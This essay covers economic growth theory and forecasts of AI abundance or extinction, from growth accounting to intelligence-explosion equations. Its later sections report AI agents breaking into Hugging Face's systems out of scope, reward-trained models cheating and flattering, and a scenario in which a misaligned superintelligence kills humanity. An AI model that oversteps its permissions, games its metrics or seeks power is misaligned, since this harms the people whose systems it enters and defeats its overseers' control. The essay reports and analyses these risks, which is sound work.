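# The economy after superintelligence: extinction, abundance and what economic models predict

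## What growth means and why superintelligence might change it

Economic growth is an increase in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it through gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP includes the price a shopper pays for a loaf of bread, but doesn't count the flour in it separately. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, a rough measure of living standards. Expectations about AI's effect on GDP per person range from almost no change to the end of scarcity or human extinction. In June 2025, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas plotted this range on one chart.

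*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, opens with a chart of US GDP per person. GDP per person has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The chart shows four scenarios from 2024 to 2050. The first continues this trend, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. In the third, GDP per person rises almost vertically. This is the benign version of a "technological singularity", in which AI overtakes human intelligence, learns to produce everything and ends scarcity. In the fourth, GDP per person falls to zero because the machines turn on people and humanity dies out.

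The two moderate lines are hard to tell apart. An economy that starts at, say, $70,000 a person and grows 1.9 percent a year reaches about $114,000 after 26 years. Growing 0.3 percentage points faster for ten years raises that by 3 percent, or about $3,400. But 0.3 is the lowest figure in a range from Goldman Sachs economists, which runs to 3.0 and has a median of 1.5. The median would add about $18,000, and the top of the range about $38,000. So the size of the gap between the two lines depends a good deal on which number Wynne and Derr picked.

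They call both extreme lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. The lines illustrate a verbal idea and were not fitted to data, so nobody estimated how steep the climb should be or in which year the fall should come. Discussing what would have to be true for the economy to follow either line requires a few terms.

### Terms, with a bakery

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does practically all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could do the job of any colleague you only ever meet on video calls. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual work. A phone can already beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead over the best chemists, lawyers and engineers. Neither definition includes physical abilities, so either kind of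 AI would need robots or people to bake bread or lay pipes.

Both run on compute, the hardware and processing time that developers use to train and operate AI. An hour of processing time used for one task can't be used for another.

In the same bakery, the ovens and mixers are capital and the bakers are labour. If a better recipe or a better-organised morning yields 10 percent more bread from the same ovens and bakers, the bakery's total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by 10 percent. TFP is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. In 2025 the output of US private business rose 2.6 percent and combined inputs rose 1.7 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because they are rounded).

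If the bakery has $300 left after paying for flour and power, and spends $200 of it on wages, its labour share is two-thirds. A country's labour share is the part of national income that workers receive. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners.

The elasticity of substitution is the least familiar of these terms and probably the most important. It measures how easily one input or task can replace another, as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose mixing machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to bakers. If the elasticity is 2, a bakery ends up with roughly 20 percent more machines per baker, and machines take a larger share of its costs. If the elasticity is 0.5, it ends up with only 5 percent more, and the machines' share of costs falls even though there are more of them per baker. When the elasticity is below one,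 every input is essential, so a bakery with a thousand mixers and no oven makes no bread.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be at most one today. Their central question is whether AI makes capital such a close substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own.

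### Growth rates as doubling times

The differences between these futures are easier to see in doubling times than in percentages. A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2,311 years | 1.01 |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.08 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
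| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

The 30 percent row shows the threshold for "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Much of the later debate uses the same number. Davidson's threshold applies to total world output, while the 2 percent figure is for US output per person. World output has lately grown at closer to 3 percent, since it also includes population growth and faster growth in poorer countries as they catch up.

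### Capital, people and ideas

To explain past growth, economists usually start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The commonest is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is the capital share, about one-third. In growth rates this becomes, to a good approximation, growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L.

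If α = 1/3, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. The same bakers can only tend so many ovens, so each extra oven adds less than the last. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but twice as many people share it. Sustained growth per person therefore has to come from A. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*, US output per hour worked (outside farming and government) rises 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. TFP growth accounts for 0.8 points of that. The other 1.2 come from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce, though some of that capital exists only because higher productivity generated the income to invest in it.

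TFP is a residual, though, so it includes any change in output that the measured inputs don't explain. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, it rises 3.9 percent in 2021 and falls 1.1 percent in 2022. The fall in 2022 was noise rather than a loss of technology. Over decades such noise largely averages out, and the remaining growth in TFP comes mostly from better ideas.

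Ideas differ from everything else in the formula because any number of people can use the same one at once. *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, contrasts ideas with computers. Making a million workers more productive with computers requires a million computers, but one new idea can serve all of those workers and a billion more. Economists call ideas "non-rival" for this reason, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for working out the consequences. Living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people have looked for them. In the long run, income per person therefore depends on the number of people, and its growth rate depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows.

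*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a simple numerical example to show how this can produce runaway growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is then four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. One more round brings output to 1,764, so it has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49. This acceleration does not happen if technology stands still or grows at a fixed rate that wealth cannot influence.

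### The long-run record

Growth in world output appears to have accelerated over the long run. In the data that Davidson uses, the annual growth rate first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

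Roodman, Davidson's colleague at the time, fitted a curve to the whole record, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Random shocks aside, its core is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic: the rate keeps rising with the size of the economy, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. World output took 19 years to double up to 2019. By the bare formula the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, then 6, and the infinitely many still to come would all fit into about 41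 years. The full model has a median date of 2047 for infinity, give or take 16 years.

Nobody, including Roodman, thinks output will be infinite in 2047. He takes such infinities as a sign that a model is being used outside the range where it works, and that some neglected factor, such as delays in spreading inventions or limits on energy and resources, has begun to matter. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to world population and jokingly dated the infinity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and had fallen by half by 2020.

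The model also makes errors that are relevant to the present. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of its simulated paths, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the earlier data implied. The same equation does much worse when fitted to output *per person*, where its typical path explodes before 6600 BCE.

Perhaps, then, the growth rate rose in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes three eras of steady growth: hunting, with a doubling time of about 224,000 years, farming, with 909 years, and industry, with 6.3 years. This model fits the data with an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, though it has more parameters to adjust. Extrapolating from so few jumps, Hanson suggested that a further era might double output every week or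 two. I would not rely on that forecast. The model has the industrial mode taking over around 2020 and pulling the doubling time down from about 15 years towards six, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

A more basic objection concerns the data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration, and a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. In the discussion of the paper, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman also granted that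 growth may come in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, but added that growth could jump again because it has done so before.

Although the data are poor, the historical record is good evidence that growth rates can change by a factor of ten. It is very weak evidence about when the next such change will happen, so it does not reliably support the date of 2047.

### Steady growth since 1870, and what AI could alter

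If more people and more wealth once meant faster growth, we need to explain why US growth per person has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. Davidson's explanation is that, from about 1880, families in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Meanwhile, ideas became harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, yet the rate of economic growth has stayed constant. On this account, growth has been steady because the increase in researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and it should slow as population growth slows. Jones accordingly allows that AI may be just the latest big idea, the one that keeps growth at 2 percent for another fifty years.

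Callum Jones (a different Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that TFP in many countries and periods rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. An index that gains 2 points a year grows 2 percent when it stands at 100 but only 1 percent at 200. If they are right, even the plain trend line on the Dallas chart is somewhat optimistic.

How superintelligence might change growth depends largely on what kind of invention it is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, distinguish inventions like the light bulb, whose effect on growth faded once everybody had one, from those like the electric dynamo, which kept prompting new applications, and from those that improve inventing itself. They see early signs that generative AI belongs in the second and third groups. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would go further,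 because people could buy more AI systems to do research. More output would pay for more of these systems, which would find more ideas and so raise output again. This is Davidson's old loop, with machines in place of children. Whether the loop would accelerate or die out depends on how fast research gets harder and on which jobs machines still cannot do.

Charles Jones put the 2 percent line into a doctoral dissertation, but in the talk Jones expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls faster growth "distinctly possible".

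### What GDP cannot show

GDP counts what people pay for. If a family stops buying cookbooks because a chatbot gives it recipes for free, GDP falls slightly even though the family is no worse off. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's argument that national accounts may similarly understate AI's contribution when the gains come as better quality, saved time or things that markets price poorly. Health is the largest example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life. A gain like that could matter more than any effect AI has on GDP. GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise while most people's incomes fall.

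Measured growth also depends on whose welfare the accounts include. Roodman remarks that if AI keeps the economic accounts a century from now, it may include the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people.

The Dallas chart's falling line has a simpler problem. GDP per person is output divided by population, so if half the population died while automated factories kept running as before, it would double. With one survivor, it would equal the output of the entire economy, and with none, it would be undefined. The line that falls to zero makes sense as a picture of human consumption, which stops when there are no humans, but GDP per person would not follow it. Machines could go on smelting steel and building more machines, and the tonnage they produced could grow 30 percent a year with nobody alive to benefit.

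## Who expects extinction, who expects abundance and who expects neither

Several people who run AI companies think either of the extreme scenarios on the Dallas chart could happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written a long essay about each. Others expect only one, and some think both are based on a mistake about what kind of thing AI is.

### What the heads of AI companies promise

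Amodei's hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), contains the most specific claims. Its basic prediction, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, is that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The website AI for Less Suffering lists the essay's other numbers, which Amodei presents as guesses. They include a human lifespan of 150 years and growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technologies. At that rate, an economy doubles every 3.8 years and grows about sixfold in ten. Amodei calls this growth a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for, so it is more a target than a forecast.

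The lifespan figure is based on a past trend. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, and a second doubling would bring it to 150. This argument is weak because much of the first doubling came from keeping infants and children alive, and in rich countries nearly all of them now survive. Getting from 75 to 150 would instead require slowing ageing.

All these promises depend on what Amodei calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 Amodei thought such a system might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He writes in the same essay that the odds of a good outcome are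 good if people act "decisively and carefully".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, on two conditions. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman writes that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want. They must then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no single person, company or country holds too much of it. *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposes a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land, which would pay every American adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. That figure assumes that companies and land double in value over the decade. Altman took such growth to be roughly normal for American companies, so this promise of income, the most concrete one, would hardly need superintelligence.

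Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. He also speaks of "radical abundance", and treats its fair distribution as a political question that the technology won't settle. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. He calls the result "universal high income". This is the boldest of these promises and the hardest to check, because Musk doesn't say how much the income would be or who would pay it.

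### The warnings of extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. They make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a model until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that behaves well in training to end up with aims that nobody chose. If it were also far more capable than people, they argue, humanity would not get a second chance to correct the mistake. They therefore want governments to stop work on superintelligence everywhere.

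In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and its list of concerns begins with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with extinction. The signatories don't necessarily expect extinction, since someone who gives it a 1 percent chance or worries only about jobs could also sign.

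Amodei rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's view but keeps part of it. In his restatement, the usual argument for doom is that gaining power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general, and will eventually seek it at humanity's expense. He objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof, and that it assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and "personas" from the human writing they train on.

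This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but it does much less to show that the risk is low, because some characters in human writing are murderous and Amodei lists several ways a model might come to resemble one. A more modest worry remains, which is that models are intelligent, increasingly able to pursue long plans, and hard to control, and that this combination is dangerous even if nobody can say exactly how it would go wrong. Amodei and Yudkowsky therefore both think the catastrophe is possible, but they disagree about how probable it is and whether research done alongside development can prevent it.

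### One premise, two endings

Some of the people who promise to cure disease with AI also warn that it could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A system that can design a cure for most diseases can presumably also design a new disease, so anyone who expects the cures has a reason to take the danger seriously.

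*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has two endings. In both, a race between the United States and China produces superintelligence. In one ending, as the economics writer James Pethokoukis summarises it, the system has the wrong aims and kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee of company and government officials controls the system, and the age that follows is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". The committee could also use the machines it controls to stay in power indefinitely, so even the good ending might be a dictatorship.

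So a good outcome depends on whether developers can set the system's aims, and also on who gets to set them. Amodei separates the two with a thought experiment in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear in one country in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry that they might be hostile, and successful alignment would remove that worry. But even if they did exactly as they were told, terrorists could hire them, or a dictator could use them to take over the world. Even if they only traded peacefully, they might put everyone else out of work.

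Economists tend to be more comfortable with the question of control. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nobel laureate Myerson (2026) argues that AI, which promises higher productivity, may also concentrate global power enough to undermine political institutions. His argument doesn't assume hostile machines, and he regards all current predictions about AI's social effects as informed speculation.

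### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of superintelligence that forecasts of extinction and abundance share. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they treat AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". By "normal" they mean something like electricity, so they expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades.

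Their 2025 essay of the same name separates several steps that people often run together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. A breakthrough in methods does little to speed up that last step, especially in hospitals or power stations, where mistakes are serious and somebody has to vouch for each change. They also deny that a far more intelligent system must be far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have good tools, including AI, and they predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on access should be enough.

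The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, considers it undeniable that AI is improving fast in every kind of mental work, and thinks that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here". Yet the world remains much the same, and there are slightly more long-distance truckers than a decade ago. If Smith is right, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to expect no superintelligence, but so far they have been right that great capability does not quickly remake an economy. Little time has passed, though. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, and the first few years would look quiet whether the change was going to be slow or sudden.

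The journalist Derek Thompson thinks most disputes over AI policy come down to whether AI is a normal technology. He points to one way it differs from cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. People who write rules for a technology usually assume it will be roughly the same next year.

Many economists expect modest effects without having a theory of what AI is. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* describes a Stanford seminar where they met their critics. Tamay Besiroglu, whose start-up Mechanize aims to fully automate the economy, argued there that AI "effectively turns labour into a type of capital". A country can build more machines much faster than it can raise more people, so on this view the steady trend of the past 150 years is a poor guide to the future. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought the two sides were compatible, because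 the largest gains from steam, electricity and computers often came from investment in the things around them. That would explain why a very capable technology could have a slow start, although it doesn't show how high growth would eventually go.

Some of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do rather than about economics. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI researchers tend to expect AGI and most economists do not. The low estimates of AI's effect on output consider only what recent models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, could do. Someone who accepts such an estimate and someone who expects explosive growth after AGI may therefore be answering different questions.

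### Superintelligence or distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, is the best-known sceptic of large effects from AI. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, he calls both the hype and the extreme fear misplaced. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing out of speech recognition for the next two decades, because of corporate takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and software that didn't work together. He expects AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years.

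This forecast depends on a judgement about how capable AI will become. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that truly huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He, too, expects an extreme outcome if developers do reach AGI. The Logic, reporting from a summit in Toronto, quoted him as saying the result would be "Goodbye to democracy".

In the autumn of 2026, after a series of security breaches, Acemoglu turned from how much AI can do to what is wrong with it. In one breach, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was out of scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high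 score. The scores measure things like user approval or the number of tasks completed, which are poor stand-ins for what people want, and a model trained to maximise them learns to cheat and flatter. Acemoglu suspects that each new round of such training adds a skill but warps the rest of the model, and calls the result "distorted intelligence". His remedy would be to confine AI to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, and to train it on simpler measures that are harder to game.

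The economist Joshua Gans answered a series of Acemoglu's questions on Twitter and collected them in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence, and Gans replied that it is both. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

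Gans's diagnosis is more convincing than Acemoglu's, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had distorted aims and were still skilled enough to get in. Acemoglu describes a "brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more and more as people demand more from it. If distortion did limit capability in this way, it would also limit the danger. Acemoglu knows of no convincing reason to think that people would lose control of models with better training and closer monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares might well reply that nobody knows how to do the training.

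They also disagree about what to do. Gans objects that restricting the use of AI would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Gans thinks most of today's uses would never have come about under such restrictions, and would rather let people use AI and deal with the harm afterwards, as societies have learned to live with human distortions. This policy is reasonable for mistakes that people survive and can correct. It doesn't help with the mistakes Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which would leave nobody to correct them. How far readers agree with Gans will therefore depend on how likely they think those mistakes are.

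Acemoglu thinks that if AI is even half as important as its makers say, citizens should help decide its direction rather than have experts decide for them. It therefore helps to know what citizens expect.

### What the public and AI researchers answer

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, reports a survey of 10,980 US adults. Morning Consult, a polling company, ran the survey online from 11 to 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks "as well as a skilled professional", whether or not anyone would use it for them. The answers for four of the tasks were as follows.

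| Task | AI can already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The first three columns are cumulative, so the 52 percent who expect AI to run an online business by 2030 include the 19 percent who think it already can. The public splits almost evenly between those who expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and those who think it never will, with few people in between. Some of these answers can't be careful forecasts. Nearly one adult in five thinks AI will *never* write routine emails as well as a professional, which suggests that the survey partly measures distrust or dislike of AI.

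The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert into 71 percent of all knowledge work. They also asked employed people what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that, by 2030, AI will do about as well as they can. Among people in knowledge jobs, the median answer was 27 percent. People find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job, probably in part because they know how much of their own work their job title doesn't describe.

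The difference affects how the public's expectations compare with the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in the paper's model. Knowledge work makes up 62 percent of the model's wage bill, so 71 percent of it puts 44 percent of the economy's work within AI's reach, not far below the extreme scenario's 50 percent. The 27 percent answer would put only 17 percent within reach, less than the modest scenario's 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues conclude that the public's expectations are close to the substantial scenario, but using the question that produced the 27 percent answer would probably have put them much lower.

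Unlike that survey, a Future of Life Institute poll asked whether people want superhuman AI. The institute polled 2,000 US adults shortly before it published its October 2025 statement. About 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the questions, and it is hard to object to "safe and controllable". The poll is decent evidence that few Americans want a race to develop superhuman AI, but poor evidence that most expect such a race to kill them.

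The largest survey of AI researchers on extinction, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About two-thirds of them thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, as O'Neill and colleagues report, and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These groups must overlap, so some researchers expect things to go well but still see a serious chance of disaster. The heads of the companies also consider both outcomes possible.

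The wording of the question matters here too. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second number should be smaller. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to picture.

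An even larger gap appeared in the questions about timing. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69 years between the two dates are hard to justify. The surveys still show that worry about extinction is common among the people who build AI, but a median of 5 percent could easily have been 10, and the answers are three years old in a field that has changed a great deal since.

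### Whose interests the extremes serve

James O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence is mostly a way of gaining power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly, such as Altman and Musk, are the ones building the systems. In his view, their warnings of catastrophe make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to a few people. He adds that this talk draws attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of Amazon warehouse workers.

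The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute has a similar suspicion. Its *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* traces fear of an "AI apocalypse" to online communities and to "moneyed interests" that want to influence policy. Both O'Sullivan and the institute think somebody profits from the fear, but O'Sullivan expects the profit to come from too little regulation, while the institute worries about too much regulation.

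O'Sullivan's argument fits Altman and Musk fairly well, and it fits the promises of abundance even better, since a company that needs investors has an obvious reason to promise them a cure for all disease. But it fits the record on regulation badly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and which O'Sullivan uses as an example, put its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models, the same companies that were supposed to benefit. Burdensome rules can still help big firms if they drive out small rivals, but these duties applied only above a threshold of computing power that small rivals didn't reach.

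O'Sullivan's argument also doesn't explain why people who own no AI company warn of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to stop the industry from developing superintelligence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Acemoglu reports that after the breaches of 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned or conceded that the race was irresponsible. Such people have interests too, since nonprofits need donors and authors want to sell books. But these aren't the interests O'Sullivan describes, and they are small compared with what the companies stand to lose from a ban.

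According to Acemoglu, the company heads Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk have all joined calls to "pace" the frontier, meaning to advance more slowly and with more monitoring. A slower race would cost them revenue but might also protect their lead. Outsiders can't determine their motives, and knowing them wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* replies to an older article by Acemoglu that harm from AI today does not show that AI will be harmless later. That is correct, but it doesn't answer O'Sullivan's complaint about distraction, which is that attention and lawmaking are limited. The executive order mentioned labour and discrimination but attached weaker obligations to them, and Britain built an institute whose mandate centres on extreme risks. O'Sullivan's examples don't show that workers lost out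 as a result, because they include no evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have spent the effort on protecting them.

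## How automating research could make growth accelerate

In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that AI could speed up its own development. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

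That conclusion needs a further assumption, because progress could slow down even if machines kept building better machines forever. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

### Good's argument as an equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, and suppose the software does all the research on itself, using a fixed stock of computers. The simplest equation for its progress is

rate of improvement of S = S^(1−β)

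where the rate of improvement is the amount added to S per unit of time. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). The number β measures how much harder research becomes as software improves, after subtracting the help that the better software gives.

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as S rises. If β is exactly zero, growth is exponential. If β is below zero, growth is hyperbolic, and S reaches infinity at time −1/β. Starting from S = 1, the equation gives these values:

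| β | S after 1 period | S after 1.9 periods | S after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,026 |
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 400 | infinite at period 2 |

With β at 0.5, the software makes itself 36 times better in ten periods, but its growth rate falls from 100 percent a period to 17 percent. With β at −0.5, the software quadruples in the first period and grows another hundredfold in the next 0.9 periods. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put Good's claim in this form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which makes the argument one about the value of β.

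Two opposing forces determine β, and growth economists separate them by writing

rate of improvement of S = R^λ × S^(1−d)

Here R is research effort, and d measures how much harder new ideas get as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when others are already at work, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's efforts. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) uses the traditional names for these two effects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, "fishing out" for d and "stepping on toes" for λ.

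If R is a fixed number of people, growth slows toward zero whenever d is above zero. But doubling the efficiency of software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so once AI does the research, R rises in proportion to S. The exponent on S becomes 1 + λ − d, so β equals d − λ. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than d, meaning the ratio r = λ/d is above one. This ratio, the "returns to research", is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent.

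In this version, S is the number of AI workers, regardless of how intelligent they are. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The main source for returns to research outside software is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

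Chip research has been unusually rewarding, even though people often cite the 18-fold increase in research effort as evidence that ideas are running out. Over 43 years, effort doubled just over four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistor counts, so r for chips is about 5, compared with only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

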